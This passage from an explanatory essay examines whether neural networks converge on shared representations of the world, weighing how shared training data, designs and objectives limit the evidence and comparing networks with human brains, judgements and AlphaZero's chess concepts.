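Wimsatt also warned that methods can look independent when they aren't. His example was a set of mathematical models of group selection, the process in which natural selection acts on whole groups of organisms. The models all implied that group selection could rarely matter, but they shared simplifying assumptions that made it look weak. Another model with the same assumptions would have given the same result without adding any evidence. Even Perrin's methods were not all equally independent. Four of them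 used grains suspended in a liquid, and all four gave values between 6.5 and 6.9 × 10²³. These values might be too high because the methods shared a source of error.

### How much is one more network worth?

We can put numbers on the value of independence. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

likelihood ratio = P(agreement | the structure is real) / P(agreement | it is not real)

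Suppose one network has found a structure, and we train n more. If the structure is real, all n agree on it with probability 0.9. If it isn't, each agrees only by chance, with probability 0.1, so n independent networks all agree with probability 0.1ⁿ. The ratio of these two probabilities is 0.9 / 0.1ⁿ. We multiply our prior odds that the structure is real by this ratio to get the new odds.

Suppose the networks share training data, and that with probability 0.6 the data would make them all agree even if the structure weren't real. Otherwise, they agree only by chance, as before. The probability of agreement without a real structure is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1ⁿ.

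| Further networks that agree | Ratio if independent | Ratio with shared data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 | 0.9 / 0.64 = 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.9 / 0.01 = 90 | 0.9 / 0.604 = 1.49 |
| 3 | 0.9 / 0.001 = 900 | 0.9 / 0.6004 = 1.499 |
| Any number | no limit | always below 1.5 |

If we started with a 50% probability that the structure was real, agreement between two independent networks would raise it to about 99%. With the shared data, agreement among any number of networks could not raise it above 60%.

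The limit is 0.9/q, where q is the probability that a shared cause would produce the agreement anyway. If a better experiment reduced q from 0.6 to 0.1, the limit would rise from 1.5 to 9. Removing a shared cause can therefore strengthen the evidence more than adding a hundred networks. Nobody knows the value of q for real networks, and real agreement is a matter of degree. But the calculation is a reason to judge experiments more by which shared causes they remove than by how many models they include.

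### What the networks have in common

Huh and colleagues themselves observe that AI systems are becoming more homogeneous in their designs and capabilities, and that more and more systems start from the same few pretrained models. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the networks in studies of convergence mostly share a human-centred world. The main shared causes are these:

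- **Text and images.** Language models learn from overlapping collections of web pages. Vision models mostly learn from still photographs of places where people live, and a person chose what to photograph and how to frame it.
- **Human descriptions.** Captions and category names tell a vision model which distinctions people make in language. Some agreement between such a model and a language model comes from the captions.
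- **Designs.** Most of the models are either convolutional networks or transformers. Both have many layers, and convolutional networks apply the same connections at every position in an image.
- **Objectives.** Most vision models learn to classify objects or use one of a few self-supervised methods.
- **Researchers' preferences.** Developers choose self-supervised methods that produce representations useful for human tasks. A network that organised the world accurately but in a way people found useless might never become available for comparison.

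Ramidi and Scharp add that the methods for turning data into vectors may create some of the uniformity. Many of these methods rescale vectors in the same way and use the same measures of distance. Some word-vector methods in effect compress a table of which words tend to appear together, so two such models may agree because their tables are similar.

They also describe a common cause that using different datasets wouldn't remove. People who go hiking see mountains and trails together, so they photograph and mention them together. On this account, text and images have a similar structure because both reflect how people experience the world. Representations can agree for this reason even when nothing in the world matches them. Dragons don't exist, but shared stories about them explain why the English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have similar neighbours, including the words for "serpent"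 and "monster", and why pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters.

Bosch and colleagues propose that representations agree where systems share constraints, such as their data, senses, goals and resources. They call this the Umwelt representation hypothesis. It predicts clusters of similar systems, while the Platonic hypothesis predicts that all capable systems approach one representation. Researchers can always find some shared constraint after seeing that two systems agree, so to test the hypothesis they have to say in advance which constraint matters, then change it while holding the others fixed.

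### Photographs from different collections

Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a network trained on Places into one trained on ImageNet, and Huh and colleagues cite the result as evidence of "a level of data independence". Places is organised by scene and ImageNet mostly by object, but both consist of photographs that people took and labelled, and both networks learned to classify them. Even the close fit of their early layers is therefore little evidence that the agreement is independent of photography, and the late layers fitted much less well.

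A larger study, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested whether vision models that are similar on one set of images are also similar on another. It compared 64 models on 23 sets of test images, including everyday photographs, flowers, aircraft and medical images. For each set, the researchers calculated linear CKA for every pair of models, then correlated these scores between sets.

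For example, suppose three pairs of models have similarity scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 on flowers, and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on aircraft. The correlation is 1, because the pairs' relative similarity is the same on both image sets, even though some scores differ. Across all combinations of image sets, the average correlation was 0.756, so the choice of test images matters but doesn't completely change which models resemble one another.

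The researchers grouped the models by training objective, training data, design and size. Objective mattered most, and design and size mattered less. Similarities among self-supervised models were the most consistent from one image set to another, while similarities between supervised models and models trained on images with text were the least consistent. Models trained on images with text were the most similar to one another.

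Training data also appeared to matter less, but the researchers couldn't fully separate its effect from that of the objective. Only models trained on images with text had learned from the largest collections, and none of those models had learned from ImageNet. Every model trained on the larger version of ImageNet was supervised. Differences between these groups could therefore come from either the data or the objective. The researchers also included only models trained on broad collections at least as large as ImageNet. When they examined models trained on less diverse data, the similarities changed noticeably.

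The study therefore guards against convergence that appears only on one convenient set of test images, but it does much less to show that networks with independent training data would agree. The researchers also found that many pairs of accurate models had low CKA on ImageNet, so capable models need not be alike. On single-subject sets, such as flowers, accurate models were much more consistently similar. The researchers suggest that varied photographs contain many cues, so different strategies can work, while telling closely related flowers apart requires more specific features.

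### Models of molecules, materials and proteins

Scientific models seem to offer more independence, because chemistry doesn't depend on what people choose to photograph. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, including a few general language models. Some take the 3D positions of atoms and predict the energy of the whole structure and the force on each atom. Others take a molecule written as a string of characters, such as "CCO" for ethanol.

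The researchers gave the models up to 50,000 structures from each of five datasets and compared their last hidden layers. They mainly used the version of CKA that counts only pairs of near neighbours, with k = 25. On QM9, a set of small organic molecules, models that read strings agreed to some extent with models that receive atomic positions. The agreement was higher than any Huh and colleagues had found between vision and language models, although scores from such different datasets are hard to compare.

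This is one of the more independent comparisons available, because the models differ in training data, input and objective. The Orb models, for instance, learned from three-dimensional inorganic materials, while Molformer learned from strings that describe molecules in chemical databases. For the molecules in QM9, however, the string and the atomic positions contain nearly the same information. The string describes which atoms are bonded to which, and those bonds largely determine a molecule's lowest-energy shape, which is close to its shape in QM9. The models might also agree to some extent even if they represented little more than which elements a molecule contains, since both kinds of input include this.

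Models of protein sequences and models of protein structures were nearly twice as well aligned as the best comparable pairs for small molecules. But two of the models, ESM3 and ProstT5, were trained on both sequences and structures, and the comparison includes each of them twice, once with sequences as input and once with structures. Some of the alignment may therefore come from comparing a model with itself.

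Edamadaka and colleagues also tested for convergence by measuring how well models predicted the energies of 1,000 materials from the OMat24 dataset and how closely each model agreed with the best one, UMA Medium. The models had learned from calculations with different reference energies, so they first subtracted the part of each energy that depends only on how many atoms of each element a material contains. Models with lower errors agreed more closely with UMA Medium.

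Shared data could produce this trend. UMA Medium and many of the other models were trained on OMat24. A model trained on that dataset should predict its energies better than a model trained on other data, and should also resemble UMA Medium because both learned from the same examples. However, the trend also appeared within model families as the models grew larger, while their training data stayed the same. Differences in data are therefore a less likely cause, but models in a family also share a design.

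The models' training data overlaps widely. OMat24, sAlex or MPTrj supplied at least some of the training data for 29 of the 33 trained models that receive atomic positions. OMat24 and sAlex both derive from the earlier Alexandria database.

### Does data or design matter more?

The scientific models allow a partly controlled comparison, because developers have trained some designs on more than one dataset. On materials from OMat24, eSEN models trained on OMat24 were more similar to EqV2 models trained on the same data than to eSEN models trained on MPTrj. Here, sharing data made models more similar than sharing a design did. Similarly, the version of the MACE design trained on small organic molecules was far from most of the models trained on materials, including the materials version of MACE.

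On QM9, models trained on the same data almost always represented nearly the same information, while models trained on different data often represented information that hardly overlapped. This is hard to reconcile with Edamadaka and colleagues' suggestion that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality. Some of the models may be, but shared data explains much of the agreement.

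The MACE model of organic molecules predicted the energies of QM9 molecules well, yet its representations had little in common with those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues think that it has settled into a local optimum, a solution that works for these molecules but doesn't generalise. They note that one of the Orb models does much better on a broader chemical benchmark. But the MACE model had also learned from different data from almost all the other models, so its result could equally mean that networks with more independent training can be accurate without sharing representations. If we count agreement as evidence for convergence and treat every accurate exception as a poor solution, no result could count against the hypothesis.

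Design still made a difference. Developers trained two versions of Orb V3, nearly the same size, on the same data, but penalized one of them during training if rotating a structure changed its predicted energy. That version agreed strongly with MACE and EqV2, whose designs build in such symmetries, while the other agreed with them only weakly. Rotating a molecule in empty space doesn't change its energy, so the shared structure here is accurate. But it is accurate partly because the researchers already knew about the symmetry and put it into the models.

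### What happens with unfamiliar molecules?

Agreement on unfamiliar inputs might seem to be better evidence, because the networks can't have memorised the answers. Edamadaka and colleagues tested this with OMol25, a dataset of larger and more varied molecules than most of the materials models had encountered. They used a measure called information imbalance, which we can estimate for N inputs as

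Δ(f → g) ≈ (2/N) × average rank in g of each input's nearest neighbour in f

Suppose there are 1,000 structures. If a structure's nearest neighbour in model f is on average its 10th nearest in model g, the imbalance from f to g is 0.02, so f contains nearly everything needed to find neighbours in g. If the two models are unrelated, the average rank is about 500 and the imbalance is about 1. The imbalance from g to f can be different, because f may contain all the information in g while g lacks some of the information in f.

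Many pairs of models had a high imbalance in both directions on familiar materials, so they represented different information. On the unfamiliar molecules, most pairs had a low imbalance in both directions, so their representations contained nearly the same information, but the models predicted energies poorly. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models had collapsed onto representations that leave out much of the relevant chemistry.

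For example, suppose that models trained on crystals capture only an unfamiliar molecule's size and which elements it contains. They would arrange the molecules in similar ways because they all leave out the same details, so models that capture less about the molecules would agree more.

This result also depends on the measure. The models agreed more on the familiar materials when compared by near neighbours, but more on the unfamiliar molecules when compared by information imbalance or by a measure based on all the distances. They clustered by training data on the familiar materials and by design on the unfamiliar molecules. Unfamiliar test inputs therefore reduce the influence of shared data, but shared design can produce agreement instead.

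The models did agree on a simpler property, the intrinsic dimension of their representations, which is roughly the number of variables needed to describe each one. The estimates were about 5 for QM9, 8 for sAlex and 10 for both OMat24 and OMol25, with fairly small differences between most models. But two representations can each need five variables and use different ones, so equal dimensions are weak evidence that the contents match.

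Scientific datasets also depend on human choices. Chemists decide which molecules and materials to include, and in most of these datasets the energies are calculated with density functional theory, an approximate way to solve the equations of quantum mechanics. If the approximation gives a wrong energy for some class of materials, every model trained on those calculations can learn the same error. Protein structures in the Protein Data Bank come from experiments, but some proteins' structures are much easier to determine than others.

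### World models with different eyes

A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained such models in five simulated environments, which included moving through a maze, pushing a block and handling a rope. Each model has two parts. A frozen vision encoder turns the current picture into a vector z, and a predictor learns to forecast the next vector from earlier vectors and actions a:

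loss = ‖predictor(z₁ … z_t, a₁ … a_t) − z_{t+1}‖²

The researchers varied only the encoder. They used four sizes of DINOv2, SigLIP (trained on images with text), MAE (trained to fill in missing parts of images) and ResNet, an older convolutional network. DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE are vision transformers. All the predictors were six-layer transformers.

Li and colleagues used mutual kNN to compare each predictor with the one for the smallest DINOv2, which planned actions most reliably. The SigLIP and MAE predictors became more similar to it during training in most environments. The ResNet predictor remained far from it. The overall pattern held when the SigLIP or MAE predictor was the reference. It also held when training lasted up to 50 passes through the data, although similarity no longer rose steadily and sometimes fell.

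The predictors might have agreed only because their encoders were similar, so Li and colleagues also compared the encoders directly. The encoders were somewhat alike, but after the first pass through the training data, the predictors were usually less alike than the encoders. By the tenth pass, the predictors had often become more similar to each other, but they had not generally become more similar to their own encoders. The later agreement therefore came at least partly from learning to predict.

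The researchers also stitched the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and tested whether the combination could plan a route. Intact predictors for these three encoders succeeded in 88–100% of attempts in the maze and 56–90% in the Wall environment, where the model has to get past a wall.

| Early layers from | Late layers from | Success in maze | Success in Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
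| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

Most combinations worked well in the maze, but those that began with MAE almost always failed in Wall. Li and colleagues attribute this to MAE's weaker planning there, since a map between layers can't supply information that the early layers lack. The maps were small two-layer networks, so they could compensate for more differences between representations than the linear maps in earlier stitching experiments could.

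This experiment isolates one cause well, showing that different encoders can lead to more similar predictors if everything else is the same. But the predictors had the same design and objective and learned about the same simulated environments, so their agreement is almost no evidence that they would agree without those shared causes. The ResNet result is also hard to interpret, because ResNet differs from the other encoders in design but also planned much worse, succeeding in only 26% of attempts at pushing the block and 30% in Wall. Either the design or the poorer visual information could have made its predictor less similar to the others.

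### Networks that have learned nothing

Untrained networks have the same layers and connections as trained ones but have learned nothing from data, so they can show how much agreement comes from design alone. Design may explain some of the similarity in early layers, where Davari and colleagues found relatively high CKA even between trained and untrained networks. It doesn't explain the growing number of matching neurons, because Dravid and colleagues found no such growth in untrained networks.

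This control rules out only one explanation. Two trained networks may agree much more than two untrained ones because both have learned about the world, or just the habits of the photographers who took their shared training images.

### A more independent test

A better experiment would vary the data, design and objective together. Suppose researchers choose two training sets with no examples or sources in common, two designs and two objectives. Training a network with every combination gives eight networks and 28 pairs. Twelve pairs share two of the three factors, twelve share one, and four share none. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment at several network sizes, calibrate the similarity scores and include untrained networks. If similarity grew with size only in pairs with the same data, shared data would be the likely explanation. If it also grew in the four pairs that share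 no factor, none of the three could be the whole explanation.

The two sets of data should also come from different processes. For example, two random halves of the web have no pages in common, but the same people wrote both. Bosch and colleagues recommend testing less familiar senses, such as smell and echolocation, along with more unusual designs and objectives. They also recommend choosing test inputs on which models are likely to disagree, because ordinary photographs can hide the differences.

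Chemistry might allow a test closer to Perrin's. One network could learn from measured spectra of some molecules, and another from calculated energies of different molecules. Researchers could compare the two networks on a third set of molecules for which both kinds of data exist. An instrument that measures light and an approximation in quantum mechanics are unlikely to make the same mistakes. The third set should contain molecules that both networks can handle accurately, because otherwise their agreement might reflect only what they both leave out.

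Researchers could check the agreement against a known answer by building a simulated world with known rules. They could give networks several partial views of it and add the same misleading pattern to some of the views. If the networks agreed equally well on the rules and the misleading pattern, researchers couldn't use that agreement to tell which was real. If networks with different views, designs and objectives still agreed on the rules but not on the pattern, researchers would have better grounds for using such agreement as evidence where they don't know the answer.

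## Do human brains and human judgements share this structure?

Comparing a neural network with a human brain is in some ways a more independent test of convergence than comparing it with another network. Engineers didn't design the brain, and it doesn't learn by fitting captions or category names to millions of photographs. But the two aren't fully independent, because people took the photographs and wrote the texts that networks learn from. Comparisons with people also test the last step of the argument for realism, the claim that humans track the same structure as the networks.

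### Comparing networks with brains and choices

Most studies of the human brain use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields. It locates activity less precisely than fMRI but tracks its timing much better. In monkeys, researchers can also record from electrodes in the brain.

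The usual comparison is an encoding model. A person and a network receive the same n images, which gives a table X of network activations and a table Y of brain responses. The researcher looks for weights W that predict the brain from the network:

min over W of ‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term discourages large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The researcher then uses W to predict the responses to new images. The correlation between predicted and recorded responses is the encoding score. Recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would score below 1.

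RSA, which correlates the distances between inputs in the two systems, has no weights to fit. The two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose a brain region responds only to whether a picture shows an animal, while a network with two neurons responds strongly to the setting and weakly to the animal:

| Photograph | Network | Brain region |
|---|---|---|
| animal indoors | (−10, 1) | 1 |
| animal outdoors | (10, 1) | 1 |
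| vehicle indoors | (−10, −1) | −1 |
| vehicle outdoors | (10, −1) | −1 |

A regression can predict the brain region perfectly by giving the first neuron zero weight and copying the second. But the network places an animal indoors much closer to a vehicle indoors than to an animal outdoors, and the RSA score is −0.50. A high encoding score, like a successful stitch, shows that a linear map can extract the right information from the network, not that the network arranges the pictures as the brain does.

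Researchers can compare networks with human judgements without scanning brains, by asking people to rate how similar two things are or to choose the odd one out of three pictures. A network's odd one out is the picture that isn't in its most similar pair. For the cat, the dog and the truck in the first section, that is the truck for networks A and B and the cat for network C. Random guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time.

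### Vision models and the visual cortex

*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), by Daniel Yamins and colleagues, made the comparison with brains prominent. They recorded from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing important for recognising objects, and compared the recordings with many candidate networks. Networks that classified objects better also predicted IT responses better, as convergence requires, although none had learned from brain data. The best network explained about half of the variance that any model could have explained. But the networks differed in many ways at once, so capability may not explain the trend.

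In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) varied the possible causes of convergence separately. They trained eight versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer, and compared them with fMRI recordings from eight people and MEG recordings from four.

Training had a large effect. For the version with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), the average encoding score across voxels rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it, and the score for the best voxel reached 0.45. Size had a much smaller effect:

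| Parameters | Average encoding score |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The largest of these models has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its score is only 11% higher. Raugel and colleagues left the 7-billion-parameter version out of this comparison. That version's average of 0.09 is lower than all four scores, though the figures may not be directly comparable.

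To test the effect of the training images, the researchers trained three copies of the 300-million-parameter model on 10 million pictures each. One copy learned from everyday photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. All three became more like the brain during training, but the copy trained on everyday photographs scored highest, even in V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex.

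Some of the similarity therefore depends on networks and people having seen the same kinds of things, as the Umwelt hypothesis predicts. The gains from cell images are better evidence of a more general cause, because they can't come from how people take photographs. Raugel and colleagues suggest that different environments share simple image statistics, which are enough for a network to learn the kind of representation found in early visual areas.

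The model also came to match V1 after relatively little training and the prefrontal cortex much later. Regions that it matched later tended to expand more in surface area between infancy and adulthood, with a correlation of 0.88. This order might reflect how vision develops in children. But the study used only 15 regions, which also differ in thickness, speed and distance from V1, so the correlation doesn't show which difference matters. All the models also shared one design and one training objective.

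### Dimensions that networks and brains share

If networks and brains are converging on the same structure, what a network shares with other networks should also be what it shares with people. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested this with more than 200,000 principal components from networks that differed in starting point, design or training task. For each component, they measured how well they could predict it from every other network in the set:

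universality = median(r₁, r₂, …, rₘ)

Here rⱼ is the correlation between the component's actual values and the values predicted from network j. They measured each component's brain similarity in the same way, by predicting the component from the fMRI responses of eight people to 872 photographs and averaging the results. Then they correlated universality with brain similarity across components, and repeated this while controlling for each component's rank, since components with more variance might be easier to predict from anything.

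| Networks | Components | Correlation | Correlation, controlling for rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different starting points | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Different designs | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Different training tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Untrained | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most components were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain. A small number were highly universal across networks and highly similar to the brain. Very few were similar to the brain but missing from most other networks, so the details of a network's design and task seem to matter little for this similarity.

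The correlation was highest for untrained networks, so it isn't evidence of learned structure on its own. The stronger evidence is that the most universal components of trained networks had much higher brain similarity than those of untrained ones. In a late layer, the 100 most universal components of the trained networks grouped pictures by subject, such as food, sports or animals, while those of the untrained networks mostly reflected patterns of light and dark.

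Chen and Bonner also reduced each network to its five or ten most universal components. The RSA scores with visual cortex hardly fell, and in the trained networks they rose slightly. RSA depends mostly on the large differences between pictures, so this result may mainly reflect how little RSA measures, rather than show that networks and brains share only a handful of dimensions. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that people share a visual code with a very large number of dimensions, most of which researchers miss if they look only at the largest ones.

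Universality also depends on which networks are in the set. Chen and Bonner point out that if a set of networks were trained to count red pixels, the count would be universal among them. In each of their main sets, all the networks learned from the same collection of photographs. In a preliminary test with networks trained on different collections, including one of faces and one of places, Chen and Bonner again found shared dimensions that resembled the brain's.

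In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024), Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues selected sentences and images on which models agreed strongly, and others on which models disagreed. According to the summary in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026), the inputs on which models disagree most are also those on which models and human brains diverge. This result wasn't inevitable, because models could agree with one another for reasons that have nothing to do with people. Shared experience could still explain it, since familiar scenes and ordinary sentences may be the ones that both models and people have learned to represent reliably.

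### What the shared dimensions contain

The largest recent comparison is by Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They gave 162 vision models 22,248 pictures of objects from 1,854 categories. For each model, they calculated a table S of similarities between pictures and approximated it with 50 dimensions:

S ≈ WWᵀ, with every entry of W at least 0

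Each column of W is a dimension that gives every picture a weight. A dimension for animals, for example, would give high weights to cats and dogs and weights near zero to trucks. Two pictures are similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions. The researchers then matched the dimensions of each pair of models one-to-one and scored each dimension by how closely it reappeared in the other models. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance.

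The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, compared with about 0.84 for repeated runs of the method on a single model. Human raters looked at the pictures with the highest weights on 1,059 of the dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. Most of the highly universal dimensions grouped pictures by meaning, or by both meaning and appearance.

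Models with more universal dimensions also predicted macaque IT activity better (a correlation of 0.74) and human odd-one-out choices better (0.76). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of human choices correctly and the less universal half 37%. These differences are reliable, but 42% isn't far above the 33% expected from guessing. Earlier work by Martin Hebart and colleagues suggests that even a perfect model could predict only about two-thirds of such choices, since people don't always agree.

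The most important result for the question of convergence may be that a model's average universality had no reliable relation to its size (a correlation of 0.08) or to its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04). These models share meaningful dimensions with one another and with people, but larger and more accurate models don't share more of them, so on this measure the models are similar without converging.

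Mahner and colleagues also examined nine models that other researchers had trained further to match human judgements of similarity. The dimensions of eight of them became more universal, so training on human judgements made these models more like other models. This fits the idea of a common structure, but it could also reflect the choice of models, which Mahner and colleagues acknowledge favours systems suited to tasks people find useful.

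### Language models and the brain

Language models don't see, so a match between them and the brain can't come from similar optics or image statistics. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025 to test the Platonic hypothesis in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*. They reasoned that if models are approaching a representation of the world, and brains represent the same world, whatever makes models converge should also bring them closer to brains.

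They conclude that the evidence generally supports this, though less strongly for size than for some other factors. In one of the reviewed studies, Antonello and colleagues found that prediction of brain activity improved with the logarithm of model size. Lin and colleagues disputed the usual interpretation of such trends because larger models have longer activation vectors, which give a regression more predictors even if the model has learned nothing. They compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions to isolate what training added. By that measure, larger models did no better, and the contribution of training may even have shrunk with size.

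Another reviewed study, also led by Hosseini, found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain nearly as well as models trained on billions. Further improvement in predicting text did not make the match closer. If this holds generally, most of the agreement between language models and brains appears early, and later gains in capability add little.

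Training on more kinds of tasks gave mixed results. Aw and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions improved their match with the brain by 6% on average, while Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit after controlling for model size. Training on more than one modality helped more consistently, especially in regions that process language and concepts. López-Cardona and colleagues assessed the studies qualitatively, and the recordings and measures differed between studies, so they could interpret the trend but not reliably estimate its size.

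Some brain regions that match language models aren't specialised for language. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) studied 17 people as they thought about 180 concepts, each presented in a sentence, in pictures and in a cloud of related words. Language models predicted activity better in regions that responded consistently to a concept in all three formats, including some regions that respond weakly to language. This suggests that the models and the brain share information about the concepts themselves, not just the words for them.

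Adrien Doerig and colleagues (2025) found that language models can predict how the brain responds to pictures, according to a notice from the Bernstein Network, a German network of neuroscientists. They represented each picture by a language model's encoding of its captions. But people wrote those captions after looking at the pictures, so human vision had already selected the information the model received.

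### Colour in text and in human vision

Colour allows a more exact comparison, because researchers have measured how similar different colours look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the vectors that text-only language models assign to colour words with the positions of the same colours in CIELAB, a colour space whose distances approximate the differences people perceive.

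They compared the two using RSA and a linear map from the language model's vectors to the colour space, and found a significant correspondence with both methods. Warm colours matched better than cool ones on average, and differences in how people use the words seemed to explain part of this. For example, a model learns less about a colour when its name appears mostly in fixed phrases.

On the PMI account, such a match could arise because colours that occur together in the world may also occur together in text. But human perception could produce the match more directly. The wavelengths of visible light form a line, with red at one end and violet at the other, yet people see violet as fairly close to red. A model that places violet near red has learned something about people, or about texts that people with colour vision wrote. The colour studies are good evidence that text carries the structure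 of human perception, but weaker evidence that a language model and the human eye independently picked up the same structure in light.

### Where better models are less like people

The trend that Yamins and colleagues found in 2014 didn't continue. Drew Linsley and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer networks in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023). In three experiments, networks that were more accurate on ImageNet predicted IT responses less well. Recordings of which parts of a picture drove the neurons suggested that the networks relied on different visual features from IT, and that the difference grew with accuracy.

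But accuracy and similarity to the brain don't have to conflict. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of pictures that matter to people, the networks could be accurate and still predict IT well. This suggests that networks can reach high accuracy on ImageNet in several ways, and that ordinary training more and more often leads to one that primates don't use. Raugel and colleagues found that larger models matched the brain slightly better, but they tested a single self-supervised family against human fMRI, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

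In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Jenelle Feather and colleagues tested whether networks and people ignore the same differences between images or sounds. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that people see as the same colour. A model metamer is an image or sound that a network represents almost exactly as it represents a natural one. The researchers made model metamers from noise, as in the stricter stitching test, and matched them to the natural image or sound at different layers of the network.

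If a network ignored only what people ignore, people should recognise the metamer of a cat photograph as a cat. They often recognised metamers matched at an early layer, but frequently could not recognise those matched at a late layer. Training the networks differently made metamers easier to recognise but did not remove the difference between networks and people.

Other networks often failed to recognise these metamers too, and their performance was a good predictor of people's performance. So each network had learned to ignore some things that neither people nor other networks ignore. This fits the finding that the parts of a network with no counterpart in other networks tend to have none in people. But models with higher brain-prediction scores did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers, so those scores miss a large difference in behaviour.

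Networks and people can also share some dimensions but weight them differently. An earlier paper led by Florian Mahner, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), derived dimensions from odd-one-out choices by people and by networks. The human dimensions mostly concerned meaning, such as whether something is an animal or a tool, while the network dimensions mostly concerned visual properties, such as colour, texture or shape.

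This is consistent with the 2026 finding by Mahner and colleagues that the most universal dimensions concern meaning. They also found that dimensions specific to one model contribute as much to the similarities between its representations as the universal ones do. A network can therefore have a dimension for animals, as people do, and still represent a brown dog as more like a brown sofa than like a white cat.

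These differences could fit the Anna Karenina scenario if they were unsystematic errors that shrink as networks improve. Bosch and colleagues object that many of them are systematic, which they see as evidence for the Umwelt hypothesis. For instance, standard image classifiers tend to rely on texture where people rely on overall shape, so they often classify a picture of a cat's outline filled with elephant-skin texture as an elephant. People also differ systematically from one another, as colour blindness and perfect pitch show, without all being imperfect copies of one ideal observer.

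The evidence on texture is mixed, though. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported that their network followed shape in 87% of its decisions on pictures of this kind, compared with about 96% for people. A systematic difference can therefore shrink as networks grow, but whether it does has to be tested case by case.

### What brain-prediction scores measure

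According to Bosch and colleagues, models with very different designs and training now predict brain activity about equally well, especially when researchers allow a flexible map from model to brain. Supporters of universality can read this as a sign that all the models have found the brain's representation, but it could also mean that the test is too easy.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued for the second reading in 2024. When a network's activations vary in many directions, a regression has more of them to combine, so the network can score well without organising information as the brain does. Testing predictions on new images prevents the regression from succeeding by memorising noise, but doesn't solve this problem. In the example of the animals and vehicles, the regression's predictions would also be perfect for new pictures, although the network's own distances depend almost entirely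 on the setting.

Chen and Bonner repeated their analysis by pairing dimensions one-to-one, with no regression to reweight them, and again found that the more universal dimensions were more similar to the brain. So flexible regression can't fully explain their result, though it may still inflate the scores in studies without this control.

RSA avoids fitted weights, but the researcher has to choose how to measure distance. Grujičić's *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* objects to using RSA to show that these networks explain how people recognise objects. A mechanistic explanation has to describe the parts and activities responsible for the ability. Yamins and the philosopher Rosa Cao hold that the networks are already similar enough to the brain to meet this standard. Grujičić replies that RSA can't establish this similarity, because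 different distance measures pick out different mechanisms.

To see how the measures can differ, suppose that three neurons respond to three pictures as follows:

- picture 1: (1, 2, 3)
- picture 2: (2, 4, 6)
- picture 3: (3, 2, 1)

Correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns, is 0 between pictures 1 and 2 and 2 between pictures 1 and 3. It compares which neurons respond more than others and ignores the overall strength of the response. Euclidean distance includes the strength, and is 3.74 between pictures 1 and 2 and 2.83 between pictures 1 and 3. So picture 1 is closer to picture 2 by correlation distance but closer to picture 3 by Euclidean distance. A brain that uses only the relative pattern works differently from one that also uses the strength, and RSA can support either account. Grujičić argues that we don't yet know which measure is relevant to recognising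 objects.

The argument for realism requires a definite structure that brains and networks both represent. They don't have to share a mechanism, just as a bat and a person can detect the same wall by different means. But the choice of distance measure also affects that structure, so claims that brains and networks share one are most convincing when they hold for several distance measures, without a flexible map, and when the shared structure also predicts what people do.

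### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

Chess lets us compare human concepts with those of a machine that wasn't trained on human games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules, by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human player. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that many human chess concepts could be read from its activations, often with a linear map. AlphaZero can't have copied these concepts from human players, because it had never seen their games. The similarity more likely comes from the rules of chess and the aim of winning.

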